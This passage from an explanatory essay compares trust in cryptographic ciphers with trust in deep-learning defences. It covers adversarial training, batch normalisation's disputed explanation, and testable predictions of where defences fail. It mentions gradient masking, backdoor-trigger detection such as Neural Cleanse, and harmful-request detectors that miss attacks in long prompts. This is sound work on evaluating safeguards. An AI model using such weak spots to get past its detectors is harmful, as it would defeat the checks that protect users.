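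An older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), came closer to an unexplained success, because the public relied on it for well over a decade without knowing the reason for one of its protections. IBM designed DES, which scrambles messages using fixed tables of numbers, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The designers did not fully explain how they had chosen the tables, and many people suspected a trick. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it much better than it would have with random tables. IBM's Don Coppersmith later revealed that the team had known of the method in the 1970s and had chosen the tables to resist it.

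Like these ciphers, defences in deep learning lack proofs, and the best ones have survived attacks by people who knew exactly how they worked. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 is probably the closest equivalent, because they invited others to attack it and its accuracy had hardly fallen three years later.

But deep learning mostly lacks several things that make a cipher's record so informative. AES has stayed the same since 2001, so every year of failed attacks adds evidence about the same cipher. Companies replace their language models within months, and a failed attack on one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

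Cryptographers can also track how close known attacks are to breaking a cipher. AES with its shortest keys scrambles a message in ten rounds. Researchers know attacks on a seven-round version that do much better than trying every key, so the other three rounds are a margin of safety. If someone found such attacks on eight rounds and then nine, users would have time to replace the cipher. A defence for a neural network usually has no such margin. Correcting a setting can reduce its score under attack from 60% to 1%, as happened with one of the classifiers that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

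Breaking a cipher also has a fairly clear meaning, whereas people disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful. Far more people have tried to break AES than have seriously attacked any single defence in deep learning. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, AES has been through many attacks that were at least partly independent, each of which would have exposed a good share of flawed designs.

Even so, a cipher can survive years of public study and still be unsafe. SIKE was a method for exchanging secret keys, designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the problem it relied on had been open to public study for about a decade. In July 2022 NIST selected it for another round of evaluation. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on an ordinary processor. The attack used a mathematical theorem from 1997 that nobody had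 yet tried against SIKE.

### A useful method with the wrong explanation

It can be a mistake to trust a defence more as soon as someone offers an explanation for it, as the history of *batch normalisation* shows. This technique makes networks train faster and more reliably, though it is not a defence. Engineers adopted it very widely after Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015.

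During training, a network processes its examples in small batches. Batch normalisation takes the values of one activation across a batch, subtracts their average μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies two numbers that the network learns, a scale γ and a shift β:

new value = γ × (old value − μ)/σ + β.

If the old values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, then μ is 5 and σ is about 2.24. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the new values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

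Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to a reduction in *internal covariate shift*. Each layer learns to work with the output of the layer before it, which keeps changing because that layer is learning too. Batch normalisation holds the average and spread of that output steady, which should make learning easier. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) called this the most widespread explanation, but noted Lipton and Steinhardt's criticism that nobody had rigorously shown it to be the cause.

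In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training. They reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after the normalisation, with an average and a spread that changed at every step. The layers' inputs became less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, but the network still trained about as well as with normal batch normalisation. The researchers found no link between the benefit and a reduction in the shift, and in one sense the technique did not seem to reduce the shift at all.

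Their own explanation was that batch normalisation makes the training problem smoother, so that a step that looks promising is less likely to turn out badly. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives some mathematical support for this, stating that batch normalisation can considerably reduce the slope of the error in certain situations, such as when γ is smaller than σ. In the example above, the slope with respect to the old values is at most 1/2.24, or 45%, of the slope with respect to the new ones. But a result for certain situations does not establish that smoothness accounts for the whole benefit in large networks.

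The first explanation of batch normalization, that it reduces internal covariate shift, lasted for years partly because it was vague. In *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018), Bjorck and colleagues remark that internal covariate shift has no precise definition, which makes the explanation hard to prove wrong. Santurkar and colleagues had to define a measure of the shift before they could test it, so a defender of the explanation could still say that they had measured the wrong thing.

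The mistaken explanation did little harm because the value of batch normalisation never depended on it. Engineers can see whether their network trains well, and no opponent gains if it doesn't. People who install a defence usually cannot see the attacks it misses, so they are more likely to rely on the explanation for reassurance.

### Predicting where a defence will fail

An explanation adds confidence only if it makes a prediction that would probably be false if the explanation were wrong. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being right, and its prediction would come true 90% of the time if it is. If the prediction would still come true 80% of the time if the explanation were wrong, confirming it raises the probability that the explanation is right to only 53%. If the prediction would come true only 10% of the time in that case, confirming it raises the probability to 90%.

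Nearly every explanation of a defence's good score implies that the defence will do well on more tests of the same kind. This includes the explanation that the detector relies on a confounder. The explanations differ mainly in where they imply the defence will fail, which is why testing the malware detector on apps from a single store was so informative.

Researchers could have tested defensive distillation from the beginning with adversarial examples made on another network. The distilled network should have resisted most of them if distillation had made it smoother, but not if distillation had only masked its gradients.

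The better explanations let people predict where a defence was likely to fail. The detector of generated pictures was likely to fail on new generator designs, and Neural Cleanse on triggers that work only on some classes of picture.

A predicted failure has to be specific enough to test, and the defence also has to work where the explanation says it should. For example, someone could check in an afternoon whether a detector "will miss a harmful request of 100 tokens once the prompt is longer than 100,000". The prediction that it "may not work on unusual inputs" adds nothing, because that is true of every detector. If the detector misses such requests in long prompts and catches them in short ones, its users have evidence about where it works as well as where it fails.
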